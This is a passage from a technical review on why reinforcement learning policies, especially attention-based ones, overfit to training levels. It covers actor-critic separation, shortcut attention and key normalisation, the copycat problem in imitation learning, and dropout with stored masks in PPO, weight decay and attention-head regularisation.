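A separate policy network trained only with policy gradients works badly, because the gradients are too sparse and noisy to teach it useful image features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain than the value does. They also trained another network to tell which of two observations came first in an episode, and trained the policy's features to prevent this.

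Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information the features contain about which training level the agent is in. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, giving the policy and the critic separate features reduced this information by 20% in the policy's features and raised it by 35% in the critic's. Raileanu and Fergus's account predicts this result.

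Garcin and colleagues also proved a limit on the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z;L)$ is the information that the policy's features $Z$ carry about the level, and every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. With 200 levels and values between $-10$ and $10$, $D$ is 20. Features that identify the level perfectly carry $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats, which gives a limit of 4.6. Reducing the information by 20% lowers the limit only to 4.1.

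Even a perfect policy can retain some information about the level. Suppose an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and its features record only "accept" or "reject". If some levels contain more defective parts than others, the frequency of "reject" still helps identify the level.

The policy and value networks may not need to be fully separate. In *Attention-based Partial Decoupling of Policy and Value for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Nafi, Glasscock and Hsu shared the first ten convolutional layers between the policy and the value function and gave each five more of its own. On unseen levels, this network scored higher on average than a fully shared one in 15 of the 16 Procgen games. Adding attention raised the score in eight games, lowered it in four and made no difference in four, so most of the gain came from the separation. The attention rescales whole feature channels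 rather than comparing tokens, so it is not self-attention.

The same problem could affect self-attention. For example, the relational agent of Zambaldi and colleagues computes its policy and value estimate from the same attention layers. A head could learn to attend to background cells because they help predict the value, and the policy would then receive that information too. The experiments above used convolutional networks, so they do not show how often this happens.

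### Attention that locks on to an easy cue

The clearest demonstration of how attention can fix on a misleading cue comes from a small supervised task in *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026). A transformer was given lists of tokens and had to find the one answer token in each list and output its label. Each token consisted of ten numbers and one of ten class labels. The answer token's numbers always came from a different distribution than the other tokens', so a network that learned to recognise the difference could solve every example.

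In about half of the training examples, the network could also find the answer by a shortcut, because the answer token's vector was close to one fixed vector, $b$. Looking for $b$ is easier than learning the general rule, but it fails in the other half. The answer also tended to be near position 10, which gave the network a weaker second cue.

The network had one layer and one attention head. It computed its answer from the final vector of a learned classification token, which collected information from the other tokens. The team tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with five datasets and five sets of initial weights. The trained networks fell into three groups.

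| Solution | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Biased | 50–80% | 20–40% |
| Degenerate | About 10% (chance) | About 10% (chance) |

A network that relied on $b$ when it was present and otherwise guessed would get about 55% of examples right if $b$ appeared in half of them. The biased networks' test accuracy was lower than this, which implies that $b$ was rarer in the test data, or absent.

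In failed runs with standard attention, training had stretched the key matrix in the direction of $b$. The keys of answer tokens close to $b$ grew longer and longer, while other answer tokens had keys no longer than those of irrelevant tokens. The network therefore attended to the answer when $b$ was present, but had not learned to find it otherwise.

Saturated attention weights respond weakly to training, as described earlier, which helps explain why the network keeps using the shortcut. A token with a weight of 0.001 has very little effect on the updates to the query and key matrices, even if attending to it would reduce the loss.

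### Normalising only the keys

Govindarajan and colleagues' remedy, also called QUEST, divides each key by its length and leaves the queries unchanged:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}(Q\bar{K}^\top)\,V, \qquad z_j = \|q\|\cos\theta_j$$

Normalising the keys stops a token from attracting attention by having a long key. Suppose one key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 with the query, and another has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. In standard attention the first has the higher score, because 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 is more than 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. With normalised keys, the second always ranks higher, and the length of the query determines only how sharp the attention is. The second token gets 3.3 times the first one's weight if the query has length 2, and about 400 times if it has length 10.

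Normalising only the keys led to the correct solution in 58% of all runs. Standard attention and normalising only the queries both succeeded less often. Normalising both queries and keys, the remedy for unstable training discussed earlier, succeeded in almost none, and many of those runs ended at chance-level performance.

The team attributes this failure to lost information, since the length of the answer token's vector helps indicate where the answer is. But normalising only the keys also removes their lengths. In this network, only the classification token's query affects the output, and that query is the same for every input. Its length is therefore a single learned number, like the learned scale in one of the query-key versions the team tested. Both methods should be able to produce the same attention weights, so the difference probably comes from how they train.

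The contrast was much smaller on real images. A small vision transformer reached 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet with normalised keys, 72.6% with standard attention and between 71.6% and 72.5% with different forms of query-key normalisation. The near-total failure of query-key normalisation in the toy task is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in a policy.

### What carries over to policies

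The toy task supports the earlier suggestion that a policy's keys for a misleading cue could grow when the cue happens to predict reward. Lowering the learning rate might then prevent divergence but leave the policy dependent on the cue.

Memorised levels are a harder case than the toy task. The toy task's shortcut fails in half of the training examples, so a network that relies on it keeps making errors that could push it towards the true rule. But a background that identifies a training level is reliable throughout training, and the agent can reach the maximum return by using it. Normalising the keys would not prevent this, because a query can still pick out the background by the direction of its key.

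Learning from rewards also changes the training signal. In the toy task, the network is given the correct label for every example, whereas a return does not identify the token that mattered. However, an agent that explores may reach states where the cue and the reward are no longer correlated. Govindarajan and colleagues tested their method on images, language, graphs, time series and three-dimensional point clouds, but not on reinforcement learning, so they did not measure its effect on a policy's generalisation gap.

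### Copying past actions

A policy that attends to its own history can learn to repeat what it has just done. Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns from recordings of the driver can predict braking from the light, even though the light is an effect of braking. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking. This mistake, treating an effect or a coincidence as the cause of the expert's action, is known as causal confusion.

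The same team added the previous action to the network's input in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, this improved predictions on held-out recordings of the expert but lowered the score when the network played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which adding the car's past positions improved prediction but raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. The fault cannot be detected by testing on held-out recordings, because the expert's previous action is still a good predictor in them.

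In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copying of past actions the copycat problem. A driver waiting at a red light brakes for many steps and then accelerates. A network that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake on a recording of this driver, when the light changes, but a car controlled by that network would never start moving.

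To detect copying, the team trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six simulated control tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that policies that predict an action directly copied previous actions, as expected. But diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise, depended too little on previous actions compared with the expert. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones brought this dependence closer to the expert's and raised success rates.

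A policy can misread its history even if it doesn't copy. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained diffusion policies to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed between episodes, so the policy had to track how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers added a training objective that made the image features predict this number. Predictions improved on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The team concludes that the recordings cover too few of the possible histories. A mistake by the robot creates a history unlike any in the expert's data.

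Researchers have proposed many remedies. For driving, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a transformer policy that learns which inputs are relevant to the expert's actions, and reports that it performs much better than the ordinary version when conditions change. However, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, except when an expert corrects the policy as it acts, which is expensive.

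Learning online from rewards should make copying less of a problem. A car that never leaves the traffic light earns no reward for progress, so the agent can learn from its own experience that the shortcut fails. The risk is greater when an agent learns offline or begins by imitating another agent, as Zelezetsky and colleagues' transformer did.

### A transformer agent in new homes

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a transformer that did learn from rewards. The agent searches simulated homes for one object after another, with 37 homes for training and 12 for testing. About every 256 steps, it condenses its observations into a few summary tokens. It can later attend to these summaries but not to the original observations. Trials lasted 4,096 steps in training and 32,000 in testing, so the test measured generalisation to longer trials as well as to new homes.

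Gupta and colleagues compared agents that wrote 16, 32 or 64 summary tokens at a time. In the new homes, 32 worked best and 64 worst, with most of the difference appearing after 6,000 steps. Much of this difference seems to come from the length of the trials, rather than from longer summaries storing too much detail about the training homes, because the training homes showed a similar pattern. All three agents did equally well there for about 7,500 steps, and then the agents with 16 and 64 tokens got worse sooner than the agent with 32. The team also suspects that the 64-token summaries had overfitted to the training length.

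A second comparison shows that poor test scores alone don't establish overfitting. The team normally varied the interval between summaries by up to 20% during training. An agent trained with a fixed interval did much worse in the new homes, mainly because it had not learned the task well. Even in the training homes, it did worse than the normal agent did in the new ones.

### Telling overfitting from underfitting

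A poor test score can come from overfitting or underfitting. If the training score is high, the agent has overfitted. If both scores are poor, the agent has underfitted, and the cause may be unstable or insufficient training or a network that cannot represent a good policy. More training levels can sometimes help even then. In a harder version of CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of levels, training scores also rose as levels were added, perhaps because a larger set includes more easy levels to learn from.

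Scores over the course of training can also help distinguish overfitting from underfitting. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents on the five-box Thrower from a single starting state, the test return first improved and then fell while the agents continued to fit the training case. An underfitted agent would be unlikely to show this pattern.

The score from random actions is also a useful baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured it for eight Procgen games. In Heist, convolutional agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on unseen levels, while random actions scored 3.15. After 25 million steps, the agents had clearly overfit, reaching 6.94 on the training levels, where random actions scored 3.54, without improving on the unseen levels.

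In Nafi and colleagues' comparison, four kinds of network scored between 2.6 and 3.6 on unseen Heist levels. These scores are all close to Keshari's random baseline, so the ranking is weak evidence of which network generalises best. The two studies used different test levels, so the comparison with the baseline is only approximate.

Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. In Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, five times the random score of 1.17. When they always took the most probable action, the same agents scored 0.60, which would look like a failure to learn. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better. A generalisation gap is therefore meaningful only if the agent chooses actions by the same rule in training and test scores.

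These checks can show that a policy has overfitted, but not which cue it relies on. One way to find out is to change only the suspected cue, for example by recolouring the background of a training level. If the return drops sharply, the policy depends on the background. If it doesn't, the agent may have memorised the level by some other feature, such as the layout of its platforms.

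## Do dropout, weight decay and penalties on attention heads work in reinforcement learning?

Researchers have long used dropout and weight decay to reduce overfitting in supervised learning. Both can also help reinforcement learning agents perform better on unseen levels, but the usual way of applying dropout can break policy-gradient training. Methods that act on whole attention heads come mainly from machine translation, and there is little evidence that they help policies.

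### Dropout and its masks

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal numbers to zero at each training pass. With a dropout rate of $p$, each number $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \dfrac{x}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

During training, dropout sets each feature to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining features by $1-p$, which keeps the average value the same. A mask records which features are kept. Since any feature may be set to zero, the network cannot depend too heavily on one of them. Developers usually turn dropout off once training ends.

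A transformer has several places where dropout can act:

- Unit dropout removes individual numbers from the token vectors.
- Attention dropout removes individual attention weights after softmax, so that one token temporarily gets no information from another.
- Token dropout removes a whole token from the input.
- Head dropout removes the entire output of an attention head.

The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists unit dropout and attention dropout among the standard techniques for transformers, with typical rates of 0.1 for large datasets and 0.3 for smaller ones.

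Attention dropout affects concentrated attention most. In the game example from the first section, the player's token gives a weight of 0.7 to the coin and 0.1 to each of the three other tokens. If dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes only the wall's weight, the remaining weights still sum to 1 after rescaling, but if it removes only the coin's weight, they sum to 0.33 and carry no information about the coin.

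*AttentionDrop* (2025) goes further and masks each token's largest attention weights, so that the network has to use the others. Its tests include image classification. Such masking could be riskier in a policy, because an agent that briefly loses sight of the only enemy on the screen may die.

### Why new masks break policy gradients

A classifier can use a new dropout mask in every pass because the correct label stays the same. A policy-gradient agent, however, samples an action while it plays, and the update later recomputes that action's probability. If the update uses a new mask, the two probabilities effectively come from different networks.

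Suppose a policy chooses between left and right. Four hidden units contribute 2, 1, −1 and −1 to the logit for left, and the logit for right is 0. Without dropout, the logit for left is 1, so the policy chooses left with probability 0.73. A dropout rate of 0.5 removes each unit's contribution with probability 0.5 and doubles the contributions that remain.

During play, the mask happens to keep the first and third units. The logit is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, the probability of left is 0.88, and the agent goes left. At the update, a new mask keeps the second and fourth units. The logit is now 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the probability is 0.50. PPO works with the ratio of the two:

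$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s,m')}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a|s,m)} = \frac{0.50}{0.88} \approx 0.57$$

Here $m$ is the mask from play and $m'$ the new one. The weights have not changed, so the ratio should be 1. PPO typically removes the incentive to move the ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. If going left turned out badly, PPO makes no correction, because the ratio makes the action look much less likely than before. If it turned out well, PPO updates the policy at little more than half strength. With the masks swapped, the ratio would be 1.76, and PPO would make no update for an action that turned out well.

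A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, does not limit the ratio, so large errors can reach the weights. Suppose a robot's policy draws each action from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which has a magnitude of about 10 for a typical action. If a new dropout mask moves the mean by 0.5, an action at the old mean has a gradient of magnitude 50, and its log-probability falls by 12.5.

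### Storing the mask

In *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) proposed consistent dropout, which saves each dropout mask with the state, action and reward, then applies the same mask in the update.

Their derivation treats the mask as part of the agent's choice. At each step the agent picks an action and a mask, with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a,m|s) = p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a|s,m)$$

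The environment responds only to the action, so the next state, the reward and the advantage $A(s,a)$ do not depend on the mask. The policy gradient needs the gradient of the log-probability of the whole choice:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a,m|s) = \nabla_\theta \log p(m) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s,m) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s,m)$$

The term with $p(m)$ vanishes because the probability of a mask depends on the dropout rate and not on the network's weights. The policy gradient is therefore

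$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s,m)\big]$$

where $m$ is the mask from play. An update that reuses this mask is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.

The same paper gives a second correct method, which averages over all possible masks:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \sum_m p(m|s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s,m)$$

The average gives more weight to masks that made the chosen action likely. If the two masks in the example were the only ones, and equally probable, the correct weights after going left would be 0.64 and 0.36. Drawing a new mask at random weights them equally, which biases the gradient. Hausknecht and Wagener tried to estimate this average with 100 masks per action, but the estimate was so noisy that training on HalfCheetah remained very unstable. Storing one mask takes much less computation and only one bit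 of memory per unit, often less than the state itself.

### Tests of stored and new masks

At the time, none of six popular reinforcement learning frameworks supported dropout. Hausknecht and Wagener added ordinary dropout, with new masks at each update, to the policy networks in three of them and trained agents on HalfCheetah:

- In Tianshou, five of 16 A2C runs ended with enormous negative returns, and all 16 PPO runs stopped early because of invalid numbers.
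- In RLlib, five of six A2C runs and two of six PPO runs became unstable.
- In Stable-Baselines3, every run finished, but seven of 12 A2C runs had very large losses, and PPO's returns were 21% lower on average than without dropout.

The results depended on the details of each setup. All five of Tianshou's failed A2C runs were among the eight that did not clip actions to the allowed range. In Stable-Baselines3, PPO networks with ReLU activations scored higher with a dropout rate of 0.1 than without it. Each setting was apparently run only once, so individual comparisons are unreliable, but a single programming error is unlikely to explain failures in three separate codebases.

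The main experiments compared new and stored masks over three runs each. The table gives returns as a percentage of those without dropout. Walker2d is a two-legged robot and Breakout is an Atari game.

| Task | Dropout rate | A2C, new masks | A2C, stored masks | PPO, new masks | PPO, stored masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0 | 77 | 61 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 0 | 49 | 7 | 55 |
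| Walker2d | 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 27 | 91 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 0 | 104 | 108 | 104 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 0 | 98 | 31 | 108 |
| Breakout | 0.1 | 0 | 112 | 64 | 77 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 53 | 28 |

Stored dropout masks restored A2C's performance on all four tasks and usually improved PPO's. The exception was Breakout at a dropout rate of 0.5, where the policies may have become too deterministic. On Atari games, Hausknecht and Wagener found that policy entropy fell quickly with stored masks, whereas a little dropout with new masks seemed to raise it.

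The PPO columns also differ in their use of early stopping, which ends a round of updates when the new policy has moved too far from the old one. The agents with stored masks used it. With new masks, it stopped the updates almost at once, so the researchers had to turn it off.

Transformers were especially sensitive to dropout. Hausknecht and Wagener passed the same state twice through untrained networks, with a different dropout mask each time, and measured how far the most likely action moved. In a plain three-layer network, it moved by 0.04 on average at a dropout rate of 0.1 and by 0.23 at a rate of 0.75. In a four-layer GPT-style transformer, it moved by 0.26 at a rate of only 0.1. One likely reason is that transformers apply dropout in more places. With dropout on the input, the attention weights and the output of each sub-layer, a four-layer transformer has 13 dropout steps, while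 the plain network had two.

On HalfCheetah, GPT policies trained with PPO learned stably at every dropout rate with stored masks, but did no better than random at any rate with ordinary dropout, which uses new masks. The paper lists the same early-stopping threshold for both versions, so the agents with new masks may have failed because PPO kept halting their updates, rather than because the updates did damage.

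These experiments measured stability rather than generalisation, because the agents trained and played in the same environments. Agents without dropout did slightly better on average, as expected when there are no new levels to prepare for. Turning dropout off after training improved the performance of agents that had used stored masks by about 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 46% at a rate of 0.5.

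### When ordinary dropout helps

Dropout with new masks at each update does not always harm performance. MetaMorph is a transformer policy that controls many different simulated robots, with one token for each limb. Its developers credited much of its performance to position signals added to the tokens. Xiong, Beck and Whiteson (2023), in *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation*, noticed that the code also applied dropout to the tokens, with new masks at each update. When they tested the two operations separately, dropout accounted for most of the improvement and the position signals for very little.

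Dropout's benefit seems to have little to do with overfitting. PPO's probability ratios stayed stable with dropout but spread out widely during each round of updates without it, a sign that the policy was changing too fast. Dropout may have slowed these changes, since noisy ratios often fall outside PPO's limits and then no longer contribute to the update. Xiong and colleagues got similar performance without dropout by lowering PPO's early-stopping threshold from 0.2 to 0.03 or 0.05, which limits policy changes without adding noise.

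Another common arrangement uses dropout during updates but not while the agent plays, and the mismatch remains. In the left-or-right example, the agent would go left with probability 0.73 while playing, and a mask that lowers this to 0.50 at the update would produce a ratio of 0.68.

In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) studied this arrangement in convolutional networks on six Procgen games and nine Atari games. Agents with a dropout rate of 0.1 generally did worse than agents without it, and their returns fluctuated more. The team then turned dropout off for the last updates of each round, keeping the total number of updates the same. These last updates train the exact policy that will collect the next batch of data, so PPO's limits apply to it correctly.

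With the extra phase, agents with dropout outperformed those without it on both the training levels and 500 unseen Procgen levels. The generalisation gap on Procgen was fairly small, so Mohamad and colleagues also used a task with stronger overfitting, in which the agent must locate a given patch in a microscope image of tissue. Dropout with the extra phase improved both training and test scores on this task and narrowed the gap. This is good evidence that dropout can help a policy generalise once the mismatch is controlled. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers report the better of two ways of dividing the updates, with three seeds each. They did not compare their method with stored masks.

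The mismatch may also explain why *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019) found that dropout tended to help only off-policy algorithms in continuous control. The off-policy algorithm it tested was SAC, which updates its policy on newly sampled actions and so does not need the probabilities of old actions.

Offline training can avoid the problem too. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) describes a transformer that learns to control teams of agents from recorded data, with token dropout at a rate of 0.05 or 0.1. The transformer's average performance was 63.6 without token dropout and between 64.5 and 66.2 with it, a modest gain that held across several settings.

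### Stored randomness in language models

Modern language models usually don't use dropout, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They apply the same idea of storing and reusing a choice to mixture-of-experts models, to reduce the mismatch between the generating and training programs. In one 30-billion-parameter model, the two programs selected different experts in at least one layer for 94% of tokens. Reusing the generator's selection during training halved the measured divergence between the programs, to about the level of a model without separate experts.

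The parallel with dropout is inexact because the derivation for stored masks requires $p(m)$ to be independent of the network's weights, and the choice of experts depends on those weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the gradient bias caused by reusing old expert choices.

Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, used dropout to create variety rather than to prevent overfitting. The model in this work reasons by feeding its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing out its steps. This process has no randomness, so every attempt at a problem comes out the same and GRPO has nothing to compare. Jung gave each attempt its own mask, kept it fixed throughout the reasoning and reused it in the update. For a group of $K$ attempts, the expected gradient at the start of an update is

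$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\nabla_\theta J$$

so it points in the right direction and is only slightly too small, by about 3% for the 32 attempts in the experiments. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 27.3% to 29.0%. The same base model scored 62.5% before its conversion to this kind of reasoning, so the result mainly shows that training with stored masks can work in a transformer that learns from rewards.

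### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages large weights. In its simplest form, also called L2 regularisation, it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Weight decay pulls each weight a little towards zero at every update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. A network with smaller weights usually responds less sharply to small differences in its input, such as the background details that identify a training level. In an attention layer, weight decay also counteracts the growth of the logits. If the query and key matrices both shrink by 10%, every logit shrinks by 19%. Unlike dropout, weight decay adds no randomness, so it does not distort PPO's ratio.

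Cobbe and colleagues tested dropout and weight decay on CoinRun, with 500 training levels and a convolutional network. Without regularisation, agents solved 99.2% of the training levels and 80.3% of unseen ones. Both methods noticeably reduced this gap, and weight decay reduced it more than dropout. The best settings were a weight decay penalty of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and a dropout rate of 0.1. The dropout agents learned more slowly and trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

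For comparison, agents trained without regularisation solved 84.8% of unseen levels when trained on 1,000 levels and 90.9% when trained on 2,000. If a program can easily generate new levels, adding them is probably a better first step than tuning a penalty.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that making the agent's behaviour more random improved generalisation more than either weight decay or dropout did. This held whether they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or raised the bonus for policy entropy. Combining weight decay, batch normalisation and altered images worked only slightly better than using the best of the three alone. They suggest that these methods may address similar causes of overfitting.

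Hausknecht and Wagener inspected the CoinRun code and found that it already used a variant of stored masks, which the CoinRun paper does not mention. This may explain why dropout helped PPO here but hurt it in many other tests. They also cite a 2018 study in which a dropout rate of 0.1 combined with weight decay improved the performance of Q-learning agents on altered versions of Atari games but slowed training.

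There is less reason to regularise the value network (the critic) in this way. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* found that conventional regularisation of the policy network was generally enough, and that regularising the value network usually did not help. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a theoretical result that may be relevant: adding an L2 penalty is equivalent to training with a lower discount factor. Where this holds, a strong penalty would make an agent more short-sighted.

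The CoinRun results come from convolutional networks, so they don't show how much weight decay helps an attention policy. Weight decay, like key normalisation, would not remove a shortcut that works on every training level.

### Why attention heads become redundant

The attention formula doesn't require heads to differ. All the heads in a layer receive the same tokens, and training adjusts them all to reduce the same loss. They start with different random weights, but if attending to the coin reduces the loss, every head may learn to do it. The layer adds up the heads' contributions, so one head that contributes 3 has the same effect on the loss as two that contribute 1.5 each.

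In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig removed a large share of the attention heads from trained language transformers with little loss of performance, and reduced some layers to a single head (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*). The same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*). Translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale.

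An attention head that can be removed after training may still have helped during training, because extra heads give the network more chances to learn a useful pattern early on. They may do less for generalisation if most of them end up attending to the same misleading cue.

### Penalties and dropout for heads

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, added a term $\lambda D$ to the training objective of a translation model, which the model learns to maximise. $D$ is higher when the heads differ. They tried three versions, which compare the heads' value vectors, their attention weights or their outputs. For $H$ heads with outputs $O^1, \dots, O^H$, the output version is

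$$D_{\text{output}} = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{O^i \cdot O^j}{\|O^i\|\,\|O^j\|}$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two outputs. Two heads with identical outputs give $D = -1$, and two with perpendicular outputs give $-0.5$. The value-vector version has the same form. The version for attention weights multiplies the weights that two heads give to the same token and adds up the products. For one token's attention, with weights $A^i_k$ from head $i$ to token $k$, it is

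$$D_{\text{position}} = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_k A^i_k A^j_k = -\sum_k \bar{A}_k^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the average weight that the heads give to token $k$. The right-hand side shows that this version does not strictly reward disagreement. With two heads and four tokens, $D$ is −0.94 if both heads give 0.97 of their weight to the coin, and −0.48 if one of them switches to the enemy. It reaches its maximum of −0.25 if both spread their attention evenly, although the two heads are then identical.

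The attention-weight version therefore resembles TQL's entropy target, which also applies to weights averaged over heads, and has the same drawback for policies that see camera images. The output version targets duplicate heads more directly, but two heads can produce different outputs that are equally specific to the training levels. Li and colleagues improved translation between English and German and from Chinese to English, but did not test reinforcement learning agents.

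In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) instead removed whole attention heads at random during training. The dropout rate starts high, to stop a few heads from dominating, and falls to zero while the learning rate warms up. It then rises for the rest of training to limit overfitting. They tested the method on translation and text classification.

DropHead would distort PPO's probability ratio, just as unit dropout does, if new masks were drawn for the update. Storing the masks would take only 16 bits per step for a network with four layers of four heads.

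*Regularization Techniques for Attention Layers in Transformer Models*, a student blog post, compares several of these ideas on small images. Without regularisation, a six-layer transformer fitted the training images almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 60% of test images with ten categories and about 30% with 100. Removing heads, preventing all tokens from attending to randomly chosen ones, and penalising similar attention weights between heads each raised test accuracy somewhat, but large gaps between training and test accuracy remained. Short training runs of one small classifier are also weak evidence about reinforcement learning policies.

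### An agent that chooses its number of heads

In *Dynamically Choosing the Number of Heads in Multi-Head Attention* (2024), Duarte, Lau and colleagues let a reinforcement learning agent choose how many attention heads to use at each step. They reasoned that a game may need few heads while it is easy and more as it gets harder.

The agent attends to regions of an Atari screen, using queries that come from a recurrent memory rather than from the regions themselves. A second small policy takes the same memory as input and chooses how many heads to use, and the network sets the outputs of the remaining heads to zero. This resembles dropout with a learned mask. Unlike in standard dropout, the probability of each mask depends on the network's weights, so it contributes to the gradient, and the agent learns from rewards how many heads to use.

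Duarte and colleagues trained two agents per setting with A2C on three games. The table shows the median score over 100 test games per agent.

| Game | Four heads, fixed | Up to four heads, chosen | Up to eight heads, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 417 | 420 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Seaquest | 50,850 | 32,885 | 54,735 |

The choice of heads made no significant difference in Breakout or Space Invaders. The Seaquest results are hard to interpret because the two agents with up to four heads differed so much, averaging 47,469 and 24,144. Choosing the number of heads did not speed up learning either. It also did not save computation, because the program calculated every head before discarding some.

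The agents also did not consistently use more heads as the game became harder. In Seaquest, one of the two agents with up to eight heads began with mostly two and moved to three, while the other began with five and moved to two. The attention maps often overlapped, both in these agents and in those with four fixed heads. The reward did not discourage this overlap, and Duarte and colleagues suggest that a better version could take it into account. All three games used the same environments for training and testing, so the effect on generalisation remains unknown.

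## Does restricting attention to fewer inputs improve generalisation?

In the main experiment on this question, Horsch and colleagues found that restricting attention raised scores on unseen levels in all ten games. However, the agents also scored higher on the training levels in nine of the ten, which means much of the gain came from learning the games better rather than from overfitting less.

Restricting attention should help most when the right action depends on only a few parts of the screen. In the Procgen game dodgeball, the agent has to avoid walls, enemies and thrown balls, and can mostly ignore whatever is far away. In maze, however, the best move can depend on almost every wall. The relevant parts of the screen also change from moment to moment, so a designer cannot delete the rest in advance.

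### Why a learned mask may fail on new levels

One established approach is to train a second network that takes the image as input and outputs a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the pixels that the second network scores as irrelevant.

Horsch and colleagues object that the masking network is trained on the same levels as the policy, so it can overfit too. Each of its outputs may depend on the whole image. An unfamiliar background could therefore change the mask everywhere, and the mask might remove an enemy from the policy's input or let through distractions it used to hide.

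Their alternative decides separately, for each pair of tokens, whether one can attend to the other. In the first layer, the decision depends only on those two tokens. With 64 tokens there are 4,096 ordered pairs, so if a new level changes one token, 3,969 of the first-layer decisions (97%) stay the same. Decisions in later layers depend on tokens that contain information from other tokens, but if masks in earlier layers blocked most connections, that information comes from fewer inputs.

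The argument is weaker when a new background changes most of the tokens. The mask also does not restrict the convolutional network that produces the tokens, and each token already combines neighbouring pixels. A mask can also keep the wrong input, such as a background token that identifies the training level.

### How the pair mask works

The mask comes from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next instead of choosing actions. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, used it to find which objects influence which others. In the version for policies, each layer computes an extra query $q^m_i$ and key $k^m_j$ for every token and draws a random 0 or 1 for each pair:

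$$M_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ with probability } \ \sigma\big(q^m_i \cdot k^m_j + \beta\big)$$

Token $i$ may read token $j$ only if $M_{ij} = 1$. The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and the constant $\beta$ affects how many connections are open at the start of training. The attention weights, with $z_{ij}$ as the ordinary logits, become

$$w_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}\,e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k M_{ik}\,e^{z_{ik}}}$$

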